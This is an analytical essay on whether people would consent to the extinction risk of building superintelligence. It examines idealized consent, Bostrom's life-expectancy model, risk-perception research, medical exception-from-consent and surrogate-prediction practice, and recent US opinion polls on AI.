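Idealization is common in philosophy, but Enoch argues that it is legitimate only if it has a rationale that fits the reason for caring about actual responses. Suppose a theory says that a thing is red if and only if it looks red. A white wall under a red lamp is a counterexample, so the theorist revises the theory to say that a thing is red if it would look red to normal observers in good light. In Enoch's view, whether this revision is reasonable or merely evades the counterexample depends on why the theorist tied colour to appearances. If the reason had to do with how things look to actual observers, the revision abandons it.

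Enoch's conclusion that hypothetical consent can sometimes serve non-alienation but never sovereignty rests on this test. A mother might oppose advanced AI because she wants above all to protect her sick child, without having heard that AI might help to find a treatment. Learning this might change her answer, and the new answer would better express her commitment. But if a defender imagines her without that commitment, arguing that a perfectly rational person would care less about one child, the new answer no longer expresses anything of hers. Enoch's test therefore gives the defender another reason to appeal to what people would consent to if they were informed, rather than if they were fully rational.

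In an earlier paper, *Why Idealize?* (2005), Enoch gave an example that clarifies the defender's difficulty. Changing a watch's battery makes sense because the time does not depend on what the watch shows, and a better watch tracks it more reliably. If the watch's reading determined the time, there would be no such reason to change the battery. A defender of AI can treat people's answers as evidence of an independent fact, whether AI is a good bet for them. Correcting for ignorance and error then makes sense, but the risk is justified because AI is a good bet, and consent is only evidence that it is. If people's answers are instead what makes the risk permissible, the defender needs some other reason to replace them.

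Enoch also complained that philosophers tend to start with people's actual responses and idealize only when those give the wrong results, which he considered ad hoc. One could make the same complaint about a defender who would have welcomed a favourable poll but appeals to informed consent only after an unfavourable one.

Some theories of well-being hold that something is good for a person because the person wants it. Most of these theories count only informed wants, and Enoch argued that they have no good reason for this restriction. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) replied that the reason is obvious. Someone who wants a thing because they misunderstand it wants only what they imagine it to be, and information gives them an accurate picture of what they are choosing.

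Sobel's example is a test of which ice cream a person likes best. A careful tester would have the person cleanse their palate between flavours and vary the order, so that a trace of toothpaste doesn't spoil the first one. These steps give the person a more accurate experience of each flavour without assuming that any flavour should win. The tester could even run the test double-blind.

Enoch was not persuaded and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. The philosopher Dale Dorsey has since argued that both critics and defenders of idealization overlook how different its roles can be. Dorsey thinks theories that base a person's good on their attitudes do require idealization, but not the usual kind.

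Sobel's defence concerns what is good for people, not what others may do to them, but part of it also applies to consent. A patient who signs a form while misunderstanding the operation has not given informed consent to it. Sobel's defence also suggests that anyone defending a hypothetical consent claim about AI should specify what people need to know before finding out how they would answer once they knew it. They should also correct mistakes that make people too relaxed about AI as readily as those that make them too afraid.

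It is hard to give people an accurate picture of superintelligence because nobody has lived in a world with it. Even without superintelligence, Sobel argued in earlier work, nobody could be accurately acquainted with every life open to them, since a person who has had many first kisses can't experience another one as somebody who has never kissed anyone would. A briefing can at most tell people what specialists expect and how much they disagree, so "informed" has to mean something more modest in this debate than in Sobel's theory.

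### Bostrom's case for taking the gamble

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) gives the fullest argument that informed people have reason to accept a large risk from AI. About 170,000 people die every day, and nearly everyone now alive will die within several decades unless something changes. Bostrom therefore compares AI development to surgery for a heart patient, who will still have heart disease if they decline it, rather than to Russian roulette, which people can safely refuse to play. Superintelligence might cure ageing and most illnesses, and for people alive today that could be worth a substantial chance of dying sooner.

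The simplest version of the argument compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Let *p* be the chance that the launch kills everyone immediately, L1 the average number of years people can expect to live if it succeeds, and L0 the number they can expect without it. A launch gives a probability *p* of no more years and a probability 1 − *p* of L1 years, so life expectancy after a launch decision is *p* × 0 + (1 − *p*) × L1. The launch raises life expectancy if

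(1 − *p*) × L1 > L0, which is the same as *p* < 1 − L0/L1.

Bostrom sets L0 at 40 years, because global life expectancy at birth is roughly 73 and the median person is a little over 30. For L1, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, which is about 0.07 percent. At that constant risk, the average person would live another 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400, years. The limit on *p* is then 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent.

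This figure depends mostly on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, L1 would be 60 and the limit would fall to 33 percent. It would rise to 67 percent if each year after the launch were also worth twice as much as a year now. Even 33 percent is far above what many people would tolerate, so the argument does not fail if ageing turns out to be hard to cure.

Waiting might also make AI safer, and in other models Bostrom considers how long to wait. In one of them, 2.5 percent of people die each year before the launch, while safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe by a fixed fraction each year. Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth of its value each year. The first year of waiting reduces the risk by 5 percentage points, which outweighs the deaths in the meantime. Once the risk is down to 19 percent, another year would reduce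 it by only about 2 points, too little to justify more deaths. Bostrom's formula therefore puts the best launch date a little over nine years away, when the risk is still 19 percent.

These calculations treat 1,400 years as worth 35 times as much as 40 years. Bostrom doubts that most people value years that way, since few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or ended it at once. A standard remedy is to value a life of L years at L to the power *a*, with *a* below 1, so that each further year counts for less. Bostrom uses a typical figure from health economics, which corresponds to an *a* of 0.74. Under the simple launch-or-never rule, this lowers the limit only from 97 to 93 percent. To lower it to 10 percent, *a* would have to be about 0.03, which means valuing 1,400 years only about 11 percent more than 40.

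Some people may well value long life that little. Bostrom discusses the view that a life is like a cup that is full after about seventy years, and thinks it confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that now come with it. As evidence, he cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. These patients clearly valued being alive, but they were also reluctant to trade time they were fairly sure of having for better health, so it is not obvious that they would welcome a gamble.

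### What the argument leaves out

Bostrom claims that people would benefit, not that they would consent. He says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. If pressed for practical advice, he would advise developers to move quickly toward advanced AI and then be ready to pause briefly before fully deploying it. When a critic objected that the surgery comparison gives the patient's wishes no role, Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that an analysis of the tradeoffs can inform the patient's choice regardless of who should decide.

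In a footnote, Bostrom explains why people's stated preferences might not match their interests as the model measures them. They might misjudge how risky AI is, misunderstand their own interests, or shade their answers to sound respectable. They might also care about a grandchild who has many more years to lose, or about generations not yet born. A defender could discount an answer for any of the first three reasons, but not for the last two. A grandmother who opposes a launch for her grandchild's sake has made no mistake, since the model leaves out some of what she cares about.

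Bostrom considers only the interests of people who already exist, and leaves the loss of all future generations for separate work. He discusses concern for relatives but suggests that it may roughly cancel out, because young people who want their parents to live have a reason to hurry, just as grandparents have a reason to wait. The worst outcome in the model is death, so a future in which AI helps a few people enslave the rest cannot score lower than a quick and painless extinction. The basic model also averages over people whose interests differ. If success added 20 years to everyone's life, an 80-year-old with 8 years left would gain from a launch at any risk below 71 percent, but a 20-year-old with 60 years left would gain only at a risk below 25 percent. At a risk of 40 percent, the two could disagree about launching even if both were fully informed and wholly selfish.

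Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, accuses Bostrom of saying nothing about consent and of showing a "shockingly elitist mindset". He thinks most people's preferences are nothing like those in Bostrom's model. He expects that an average person, asked what chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, would respond with obscene disbelief rather than answer 95 percent or even 1 percent. He calls it paternalism to reply that people are confused about what they really want. He does not reject all paternalism, but he rejects the kind that offers people very long lives at a 95 percent risk of killing everyone. He would require consent from at least "a solid majority of the world's population" before anyone builds superintelligence.

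Häggström's guess about the average person is also a prediction about what people would say if asked, and he offers no survey to support it. But his objection to the model doesn't depend on that guess. If people care about things the model leaves out, the model can't show that they would accept the risk, whether or not they would respond as rudely as he expects.

Another objection is that the model can't distinguish a 97 percent chance that everyone dies from a plan to kill 97 percent of people, chosen by lottery, so that the remaining 3 percent can live for 1,400 years, because everyone's life expectancy is the same in both cases. Nearly everyone would find the plan monstrous, and if we care about future generations the gamble is worse, because it will probably leave no survivors to have children. Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, not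 when the risk is acceptable, and that there may be moral reasons to treat killing people by lottery differently from allowing technology to progress. That is a fair defence of the paper, but it means that a rule about life expectancy can't establish what risk is acceptable, and so can't establish what risk reasonable people would accept.

Critics also asked why the analysis counts only people now living, when most of us would regard the end of humanity as a catastrophe beyond our own deaths. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse this view all things considered, but that it may be part of a better one and is worth working out. He added that governments in practice come closer to benefiting their present citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally. But someone can care much less about future people than about their own family and still think it would be terrible if humanity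 ended. Even a modest concern of this kind could lead someone to refuse a remaining risk of 19 percent that they would otherwise accept.

The model rests on the empirical assumption that only superintelligence can greatly extend life. If ordinary medical research could slow ageing within a few decades, people would have less to gain from hurrying. Bostrom agrees that such a breakthrough could justify a much longer wait, though he notes that progress so far has been slow. Informed people would need to know whether ordinary research can achieve this in time, and specialists cannot yet tell them.

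### Is the public's fear a mistake?

A defender who wants to discount opposition can cite research on how ordinary people judge danger. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), by the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, starts from the psychological finding that people judge how probable something is by how easily they can think of examples. A vivid story makes a danger seem more probable, so people talk about it, which makes it more vivid. Some join in because they assume that others know something, and some because they don't want to seem callous. In this way, a small hazard can cause national alarm. If opposition to AI spread like this, a poll showing 70 percent opposed would reflect far fewer independent judgements than it seems to.

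Sunstein has also described what he calls probability neglect, a tendency to react to how bad an outcome is and ignore how likely it is. In an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee (2001), the typical participant would pay $7 to avoid a 1 percent chance of a painful electric shock, and only $10 to avoid a 99 percent chance. To avoid the same chances of losing $20, the typical participant would pay $1 and $18. Human extinction is more frightening than an electric shock, so people may react to a 1 percent chance of it much as they would to a 20 percent chance.

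Researchers could test for probability neglect by asking different groups about different probabilities. If as many people refused at 1 percent as at 20 percent, that would be consistent with probability neglect but would not prove it, because people who pay attention to the numbers but accept at most a 0.1 percent risk would also refuse at either level.

In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic described a study in which people ranked 30 activities and technologies from most to least risky. Members of the League of Women Voters and college students both put nuclear power first, while experts put it twentieth. The experts' rankings largely followed the number of deaths a year. But when Slovic and his colleagues asked the laypeople how many people nuclear power killed in a typical year, they gave a lower figure than for anything else on the list. They were worried about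 an unusually bad year. Slovic found that people's sense of risk also depends on whether those exposed have any control, whether a single accident could kill many people, and whether future generations are at risk. He thought these were legitimate concerns that expert assessments tend to leave out.

Dan Kahan, Slovic and two colleagues replied to Sunstein's *Laws of Fear* (2005) in *Fear of Democracy* (2006), arguing that people's beliefs about danger follow from their views of a good society. For example, people who distrust hierarchy and commerce tend to see more danger in industry than people who value individual enterprise. Kahan and his colleagues argued that if experts treat such beliefs as errors to correct, they also remove the values behind them from democratic debate. Sunstein answered in *Misfearing* (2006) that letting politics determine one's factual beliefs is itself a source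 of error, and that a democracy should respond to people's values and not to their blunders.

Both sides therefore accept that values should count, and a defender of AI development has to show that opposition comes from something else. We can sometimes find out by asking whether a person would still have the same reason for opposing AI if their factual errors were corrected. Someone who opposes AI because they believe that chatbots already control nuclear missiles would lose that reason on learning that they don't. But no number of facts about medicine would remove the objection that a disaster could leave nobody to rebuild. Bostrom's model counts expected years of life but ignores whether people had any say and whether everyone dies together, which is the same gap that Slovic found in expert assessments.

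The usual argument for deferring to experts is also weaker here than it was for nuclear power. The experts Slovic studied thought the public was worried about something fairly safe. With AI, some experts are alarmed too, including Amodei, who puts the risk at 10 to 25 percent. A member of the public who refuses to accept a risk of that size may share the experts' estimate but disagree about what it justifies. Ignorance can also make people too calm, as Sunstein stresses about other hazards. Some people who now say they are comfortable with AI may never have heard Amodei's figure.

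A defender who points out that the public makes mistakes about risk must therefore also show that these mistakes cause most of the opposition, and that correcting mistakes on both sides would leave a majority in favour.

### How idealization weakens the test

An example with invented numbers shows how much idealization protects a consent claim against an unfavourable poll. Suppose someone first thinks a consent claim is as likely to be true as false, then sees a good poll in which a majority opposes taking the risk. Suppose also that if the claim is false, the probability of such a poll showing majority opposition is 0.8. How confident the person should now be in the claim depends on how probable that result was if the claim is true.

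The claim of consent if asked predicts that most people would say yes, so the opposition found in polling was improbable under that claim. We can put its probability at 0.1, to allow for a badly worded question or an odd sample. Under consent if informed, we can put it at 0.5, because people who would agree if they knew more might easily say no now. Under consent if fully rational, 0.75 seems fair, because that claim predicts even less about what people say now.

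The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. By Bayes' theorem, multiplying the odds on a claim by this ratio gives the new odds. The odds here start at 1 to 1, so the new probability that the claim is true is *x*/(*x* + 0.8), where *x* is the probability of majority opposition if the claim is true and 0.8 is its probability if the claim is false.

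| Claim | Probability of majority opposition if the claim is true | Likelihood ratio | Belief after majority opposition | Belief after majority support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent if asked | 0.1 | 0.125 | 11% | 82% |
| Consent if informed | 0.5 | 0.625 | 38% | 71% |
| Consent if fully rational | 0.75 | 0.94 | 48% | 56% |

Majority opposition nearly refutes consent if asked, moderately weakens consent if informed, and barely affects consent if fully rational. Majority support in the same poll (last column) would have been strong evidence for consent if asked, but would have raised belief in consent if fully rational by only 6 points. If a defender idealizes so far that majority opposition is equally probable whether the claim is true or false, the likelihood ratio is 1 and belief stays at 50 percent whatever the poll result.

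A survey result raises our confidence in a claim if, and only if, the opposite result would lower it. A defender of a hypothetical consent claim who dismisses polls showing opposition, because the respondents are too confused to know what they would accept, cannot then count a poll showing excitement about AI as support. Likewise, critics who think ignorance explains away support for AI need a reason to think it doesn't also explain away opposition.

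More polls of the same kind help less than we might expect. If five polls were independent and each had a likelihood ratio of 0.625, together they would lower the probability that people would consent if informed from 50 percent to about 9 percent. But five polls of people who all lack the same facts are not independent tests of what people would say if they had those facts, because once the first poll has established that uninformed people are opposed, the others mostly confirm it.

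The numbers in the table are only illustrations, and a defender may think that 0.5 is too low for consent if informed. That would be reasonable given evidence that most opponents don't know some important fact and that people tend to change their minds when they learn it. Without such evidence, anyone who chooses a higher number is just assuming that ignorance explains the opposition. The starting point of 50 percent is also generous for some versions of the claim. A majority might accept a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe in return for a cure for cancer, but they are less likely to accept a 19 percent chance.

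### What else could support the claim?

Studies of people who have learned about AI are the obvious test of the claim that people would consent if informed. If a majority still refused after a fair briefing, that would count against this claim about as heavily as a majority refusal in an ordinary poll counts against the claim that people would consent if asked.

To test whether people oppose AI development because they reason badly, researchers need an experiment aimed at a particular mistake. Suppose a defender thinks people refuse the risk because they forget that they will die anyway if nobody cures ageing. Researchers could remind a random half of the respondents of this and compare the two halves. If many more people in the reminded half accepted the risk, this would be evidence that forgetting was part of the reason for the opposition. The evidence would be better if the researchers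 also reminded people of what Bostrom's model omits, such as the loss of future generations. Otherwise the experiment would only show that people respond to whichever considerations they have just heard.

People's choices about other serious risks could also be evidence. If most patients with a fatal illness accept dangerous treatment for a modest chance of a longer life, it is somewhat more plausible that people would accept a risk from AI for similar benefits. But the comparison is closest for people who are already ill, and a patient who accepts treatment risks only their own life.

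If a defender claims that the public would agree if fully rational, but cannot name the public's mistake, they have only an argument that it is rational to accept the risk. Bostrom's model could be a first step in such an argument, but the argument would still need to show that people's own values, and not just their expected years of life, favour the gamble. That is partly a factual question. Surveys can help answer it without asking for a verdict on AI, by measuring how much people value a very long life and what they would give up to protect their descendants. If those values implied that a person should accept the risk and the person still refused, we would have to find out whether they had made an error or the survey had missed something they care about. The natural way to find out would be to show them the calculation and ask what they think is wrong with it.

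## How medicine uses surveys to infer what patients would accept

Doctors who treat unconscious patients, or want to test a new treatment on them, have to predict what the patients would agree to if they were awake, and the patients can't correct a wrong prediction. Since the 1990s, researchers have been checking such predictions against what people actually say. Their work provides a standard for judging surveys about AI and a rough idea of how often predictions of consent are wrong.

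### Trials on people who cannot consent

Someone whose heart has just stopped cannot sign a consent form, and doctors cannot test a treatment for cardiac arrest on anyone else. The US rule for such research, 21 CFR 50.24, dates from 1996 and is titled *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research*. It allows an institutional review board, the ethics committee responsible for a study, to approve a trial without each patient's consent if the trial meets conditions that include these:

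- The patients' lives are in danger, existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, and researchers need a trial to find out what works.
- Consent is not feasible. The patients are too ill to give it, treatment has to start before anyone could get it from a legal representative, and there is no reasonable way to identify future patients in advance.
- The patients themselves stand to benefit, animal studies and other evidence support this, and the risks are reasonable given their condition and the alternatives.
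- Researchers could not practicably run the trial without the exception.

The researchers must also try to reach a representative in the time available or, if they can't, a relative, who can object. An independent committee monitors the data. Before the trial starts, the researchers must publish its risks and expected benefits and consult the communities where it will take place and where its patients will come from.

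The FDA, the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, says in its guidance on the rule that researchers should use this consultation to give a balanced description of the risks and benefits, say plainly that most patients will not be asked for consent, and listen to the response. They should include people likely to end up in the trial, such as teenage boys and their parents if the trial concerns injuries from car crashes. The FDA says this is not "community consent", because a community cannot consent for its members. But if people object strongly enough, the board may decide not to allow the study there. If a religious group objects, the board can exclude its members, provided that staff can identify them.

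Some patients are awake but too ill to give full consent. If such a patient declines to take part in a trial, researchers must honour the refusal, and the guidance doesn't require them to check first how well the patient understood the trial. A relative's objection also keeps a patient out of the trial. Refusal is therefore held to a lower standard than valid consent, which requires understanding.

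Vorholt and Dickert (2019), in *Uninformed refusals*, examine how much a person must understand for their objection to count. They argue that trials like these are permissible partly on the assumption that people would probably not object to being in them, given their values and preferences. Researchers should honour an objection that undermines this assumption. This might leave room to discount an objection that came only from a misunderstanding, as a defender of AI development wants to do with uninformed opposition. The FDA's guidance does not let researchers discount a patient's own objection on those grounds.

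### What the public and the patients say

Feldman, Hey and colleagues (2019), in *Public Approval of Exception From Informed Consent in Emergency Clinical Trials*, collected the surveys that researchers had sent to the FDA for 27 of these trials. The surveys covered 42,448 people, nearly all in the United States. Interviewers reached some of them by dialling random telephone numbers and recruited the rest wherever they were easy to find, for instance at community fairs. The percentages who approved were as follows:

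| Question | All respondents | Random dialling | Easily reached people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolling patients without consent, in principle | 58.4 | 68.2 | 53.8 |
| Enrolling a family member in this trial | 68.6 | 73.3 | 65.9 |
| Being enrolled in this trial oneself | 73.0 | 70.0 | 74.9 |
| Holding this trial in one's community | 86.5 | 80.6 | 89.9 |

Feldman and colleagues call it paradoxical that most people would allow a particular trial in their community although many fewer endorse the principle behind it. This is partly because not every survey asked every question, so different people answered different questions. Among randomly sampled respondents, approval of the principle was only 2 points lower than approval of one's own enrolment. *The acceptability of delayed consent for prehospital emergency care research*, a survey in South Africa's Western Cape province, asked the same respondents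 about enrolment without permission both in general and for themselves. If the research offered the patient a direct benefit, 69 percent thought such enrolment acceptable in general and 68 percent would accept it for themselves. If the research could help only future patients, only 49 percent would take part themselves. The gap between 80.6 and 68.2 percent in the random samples is harder to explain, though agreeing to a trial somewhere in the community commits a person to very little.

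The wording also varied. Some surveys asked whether people would "want to be enrolled", and others whether they would "be okay with being included", which is easier to agree to. Lewis, Israel and colleagues (2026) report in *Community consultation and public disclosure* on a trial of two sedatives that emergency doctors already use. Of 789 patients and relatives in hospital waiting rooms, 92 percent "agreed with or were indifferent to" the lack of consent, a figure that counts indifference as acceptance. The consultation was fairly cheap, at about $19,000 per site, not counting the coordinating centre's costs.

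More seriously, the people surveyed for the pooled figures differed in race and sex from the patients enrolled in trials. African Americans made up 16.7 percent of US respondents but 29.3 percent of patients at US sites, and men made up 42.9 percent of respondents but 65.6 percent of patients. Groups of respondents with more African Americans or more men tended to approve less, so the pooled figures probably overstate approval among the people most likely to be enrolled in a trial.

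Researchers have also asked patients afterwards. In *Patient and surrogate attitudes via an interviewer-administered survey*, Campwala, Guyette and colleagues (2020) completed 93 telephone interviews with patients or their relatives about a trial that had enrolled the patients without consent while a helicopter was taking them to hospital with severe bleeding. Ninety percent were glad that they or their family member had been in the trial, and 88 percent accepted the enrolment without consent. None remembered the consultation or had known that they could ask for a bracelet to opt out. The assumption that they would not object was false for the 8.6 percent who would have used a bracelet if they had known.

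The interviewer then told everyone that the treatment had saved lives, and acceptance of their own enrolment without consent rose to 95 percent. When the interviewer asked them to imagine that the treatment had made no difference or done harm, acceptance fell to 80 percent. The outcome could not have affected whether someone would have agreed beforehand, so these answers partly measure relief at a good result. Only about a quarter of the surviving patients the researchers could trace took part, and angry patients may have been less willing to talk.

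Scicluna, Biros and colleagues (2020), in *Patient and Surrogate Postenrollment Perspectives on Research*, avoided some of these problems by building a short questionnaire into a trial of seizure drugs. Of 317 patients and relatives, only 10 percent disagreed that they were glad to have been included, but 27 percent, and 36 percent of Black participants, disagreed with enrolment without prior consent. At least one respondent in six was therefore glad or neutral about being in the trial but still objected to how it had happened. A survey that measures only whether people are content with an outcome cannot establish whether they accept that someone else made the decision.

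### How well relatives guess

For ordinary treatment, most US states direct doctors to a surrogate, usually a close relative, who must try to choose what the patient would have chosen. Ethicists call this substituted judgement. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides it into a counterfactual question, what the patient would have decided, and a moral claim, that following that decision is right. The claim that people would consent to AI risk has the same two parts, and surveys can test only the counterfactual one.

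To test surrogates, researchers ask a patient what treatment they would want in an imagined emergency, then separately ask the surrogate to guess the answer. In 2006 David Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed 16 such studies, which covered 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 151 scenarios, most of them about life-saving treatment. Surrogates guessed correctly about 68 percent of the time. In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007), Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler add that surrogates chosen by patients did no better than next of kin, and that discussing treatment beforehand did not improve accuracy. Several studies found doctors even less accurate.

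Later figures are similar. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reports median agreement of 71 percent, with the middle half of results between 64 and 75 percent and a full range of 33 to 100 percent. Some of its studies date from the 1990s, so it is not a fully independent check on the earlier figures.

A percentage of correct guesses can flatter the person guessing. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* describes 200 pairs who considered treatment for a stroke. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and nothing, surrogates were right 96 percent of the time. But 97.5 percent of the patients wanted the drug, so someone who knew nothing about any of them and always guessed yes would have done slightly better. Statisticians correct for this with a measure called kappa:

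κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 if every guess is right and 0 if the guesses do no better than chance. Here surrogates and patients agreed 96 percent of the time, but chance alone would produce about 95.1 percent agreement, given how often each group said yes, so kappa was (0.96 − 0.951)/(1 − 0.951), or about 0.18. For one type of clinical trial, surrogates correctly guessed whether the patient would join only 49 percent of the time, and kappa was −0.02, which is no better than chance.

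People may mispredict what others would choose because they assume others think as they do. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, found that 153 people in relationships predicted that their partners would make end-of-life decisions similar to their own. This isn't necessarily a mistake, since couples may be alike. But if people have trouble predicting what a partner would accept, it would be unwise to trust an AI executive's unaided sense of what billions of strangers would accept.

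It is easier to predict what most people would choose than what a particular person would. For example, anyone could have guessed that most stroke patients want the clot-dissolving drug. Surrogates' poor record of predicting individual patients' choices is therefore stronger evidence against a claim that each person would accept the risks of AI than against a claim that most would.

### Predicting one person's choice from other people's answers

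In the same 2007 paper, Shalowitz and colleagues proposed using surveys to predict what an individual patient would want. A doctor would enter the patient's condition and characteristics, such as age, sex and religion, into a computer. The computer would then use similar people's survey answers to estimate how likely the patient was to want a treatment. This proposal became known as the patient preference predictor.

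Their preliminary version used no personal characteristics. It relied on surveys of Americans in general, including one in which 75 percent of 1,311 adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. The rule they drew from the surveys predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1 percent chance of ending up able to reason, remember and communicate, and does not want it otherwise. They tested the rule on scenarios from the earlier studies, and it was right 78.5 percent of the time, compared with 78.4 percent for surrogates. These scenarios were easier than average.

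The accuracy of a rule like this is limited by how much the people it draws on agree. If a share *q* of similar people would accept a treatment, the best guess about any one of them is right with probability *q* or 1 − *q*, whichever is larger. With 75 percent agreement, the guess is wrong for one patient in four, and with an even split it is no better than chance. More detailed data improve the guess only if they sort people into groups whose members agree more.

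Newer proposals, including the one defended in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, would use language models and information about the individual patient. According to *Predicting patient reported outcome measures*, no preference predictor of any kind had been used in patients' medical decisions as of 2024. The data may also be skewed. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) notes that medical records often contain too little information about what marginalized patients want.

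Some critics object even to accurate predictors, because they think a prediction respects a patient only if it uses information the patient would consider relevant, or at least would not reject. Someone who refuses antibiotics after years of thought about dying might resent a computer inferring the same choice from their ethnicity and level of education. This objection applies less to a personalized predictor than to one based on population data. Personalization does less to address the objection that a machine cannot appreciate the reasons behind a preference.

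*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* raises the further objection that even a prediction from a patient's own data is a probabilistic reconstruction, not an expression of the patient's will. The patient never formed the preference deliberately or authorized anyone to act on it. Defenders of such predictions can reply that respecting a patient who cannot speak means choosing what the patient would choose, however one finds that out. This reply is strong when the patient has left no instructions, because the alternative is usually a relative who is also guessing, but it would be much weaker if someone could ask the patient.

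In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea of a tool that predicts patients' preferences, but they thought surrogates should determine how decisions are made. They also worried that someone might use the predictions to deny patients expensive care.

### What survey evidence needs before it counts

Together these practices suggest five demands on anyone who uses a survey to argue that people would accept a risk:

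1. The question describes a specific risk.
2. It also describes the benefit, and who would receive it.
3. The respondents resemble the people who would bear the risk.
4. Where possible, people who object can opt out.
5. A known refusal overrides the prediction.

The stroke study shows why survey questions need to be specific. About 22 percent of the patients would have joined a trial with a standard design, while 58 percent would have joined an adaptive trial, whose design changes as results come in. A single figure for willingness to join "a trial" could not have predicted both results. Asking whether people accept "the risks of AI" is even vaguer, because respondents could imagine anything from a lost job to extinction, and asking whether they are excited by AI doesn't mention risk at all.

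Emergency trials do not always meet these demands themselves. The US rule does not require them to offer a way to opt out, and opt-out bracelets do not protect people who have never heard of them. Feldman and colleagues point out that the FDA has never said how much approval a survey must show. The surveys inform the review board's judgement but do not replace it, and a trial with 90 percent approval would still need to meet every other condition.

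The demands are not equal for the two sides of the AI debate. A poll cited to show that a majority would refuse also needs a clear question and suitable respondents. But medicine requires much more of people who want to impose a risk than of people who want to avoid one, and patients don't have to prove that their objections are well informed.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

The most important difference between the public and patients in emergency trials is that the public is conscious. The US rule requires that patients be unable to consent and that researchers have no reasonable way to identify them beforehand. Most people at risk from AI can give an answer, and since nearly everyone is at risk, nobody needs to work out whom to ask. A defender might argue that AI development otherwise resembles an emergency trial because, as Bostrom stresses, everyone will die without better medicine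 and existing treatments for ageing are unsatisfactory, but the rule still would not apply. Consulting billions of people would be expensive and slow, but under the rule impracticability is an additional condition and cannot replace incapacity. The medical model fits better for infants and people with advanced dementia, who cannot answer.

Predictions about what patients would accept are also used only until the patients can decide for themselves. Once patients in an emergency trial recover enough to understand, researchers must tell them about the trial as soon as feasible, and they may leave without penalty. The unconscious patients in Enoch's examples can likewise make the final decision when they wake up. An AI company that relies on a prediction uses it in place of an answer that people could give now.

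A review board can keep one religious group out of a trial or cancel it in one city, but a company building superintelligence could not spare the people who had refused from an AI catastrophe. Hansson's dilemma about vetoes suggests that medicine's standard may be too strict for decisions that a whole society has to make together.

Researchers can also tell survey respondents less about the risks of AI than about those of an emergency trial. Before such a trial, animal studies and related evidence have to support the prospect of benefit, and a board has to judge the risks reasonable. Specialists disagree about the chance of an AI catastrophe by a factor of ten or more, so a survey can ask about a specific risk only by stipulating one. Medical researchers who misjudge what patients would accept can also learn of their mistake from survivors or the families of those who died, which would be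 impossible after a catastrophe that killed everyone.

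## What national surveys on AI have asked and found

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late September 2026 poll by AP-NORC, the polling centre that the Associated Press runs with NORC at the University of Chicago. In the poll, 64 percent of American adults said AI in the United States was developing too quickly, and 8 percent said it was developing too slowly. This result does not necessarily contradict the claim that people would consent to the risks of AI if asked, because many of these respondents may want AI to arrive later without wanting to give it up.

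Pollsters have also asked Americans questions that come closer to consent: whether the government should regulate AI more, whether companies should be allowed to build superintelligence before anyone has shown that it is safe, and whether to ban it.

### Who answered, and who paid

NORC interviewed members of a probability-based panel, which it recruited by randomly selecting people from the population. The surveys behind Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) and the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also used probability-based panels. For Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), interviewers called random telephone numbers. YouGov's *Most Americans say artificial intelligence (AI) development moving too fast* (2026) reports a poll for The Economist. YouGov selects respondents for these polls from people who have volunteered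 for its panel (YouGov, 2026). AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) also relies on volunteers. For Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), the polling firm Bryson Gillette reached people by text message and through an online panel.

| Topic | Survey | Respondents and dates | Question | Answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
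| Pace | Labow, for AP-NORC | 2,140 adults, 24–28 September 2026 | Speed of AI development in the US | Too fast 64, about right 27, too slow 8 |
| Pace | Pew Research Center | 5,119 adults, 17–23 February 2026 | Speed of AI's advance | Too quickly 63, about right 19, too slowly 2, not sure 16 |
| Pace | YouGov | US adults, 9–11 May 2026 | Speed of AI development | Too fast 71, about right 27, too slow 2 |
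| Regulation | Quinnipiac University | 1,397 adults, 19–23 March 2026 | Is the government doing enough to regulate the use of AI? | Not enough 74, enough 13 |
| Regulation | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 1,320 adults, 16 June–19 July 2026 | Has the government done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI? | Too little 68, right amount 22, too much 8 |
| Conditions | Future of Life Institute | 2,000 adults, 29 September–5 October 2025 | How should developers proceed with superhuman AI? | Never, or only once it is safe and controllable: 64 |
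| Conditions | AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters, 10–11 June 2026 | Companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show control | Agree 82, disagree 8 |
| Ban | Future of Life Institute | As above | Same question about superhuman AI | Never 30 |
| Ban | AI Policy Institute | As above | Mandatory standards or a ban on more powerful AI? | Standards 66, ban 21 |
| Ban | AI Policy Institute | As above | A ban on more powerful AI or no regulation? | Ban 63, no regulation 17 |

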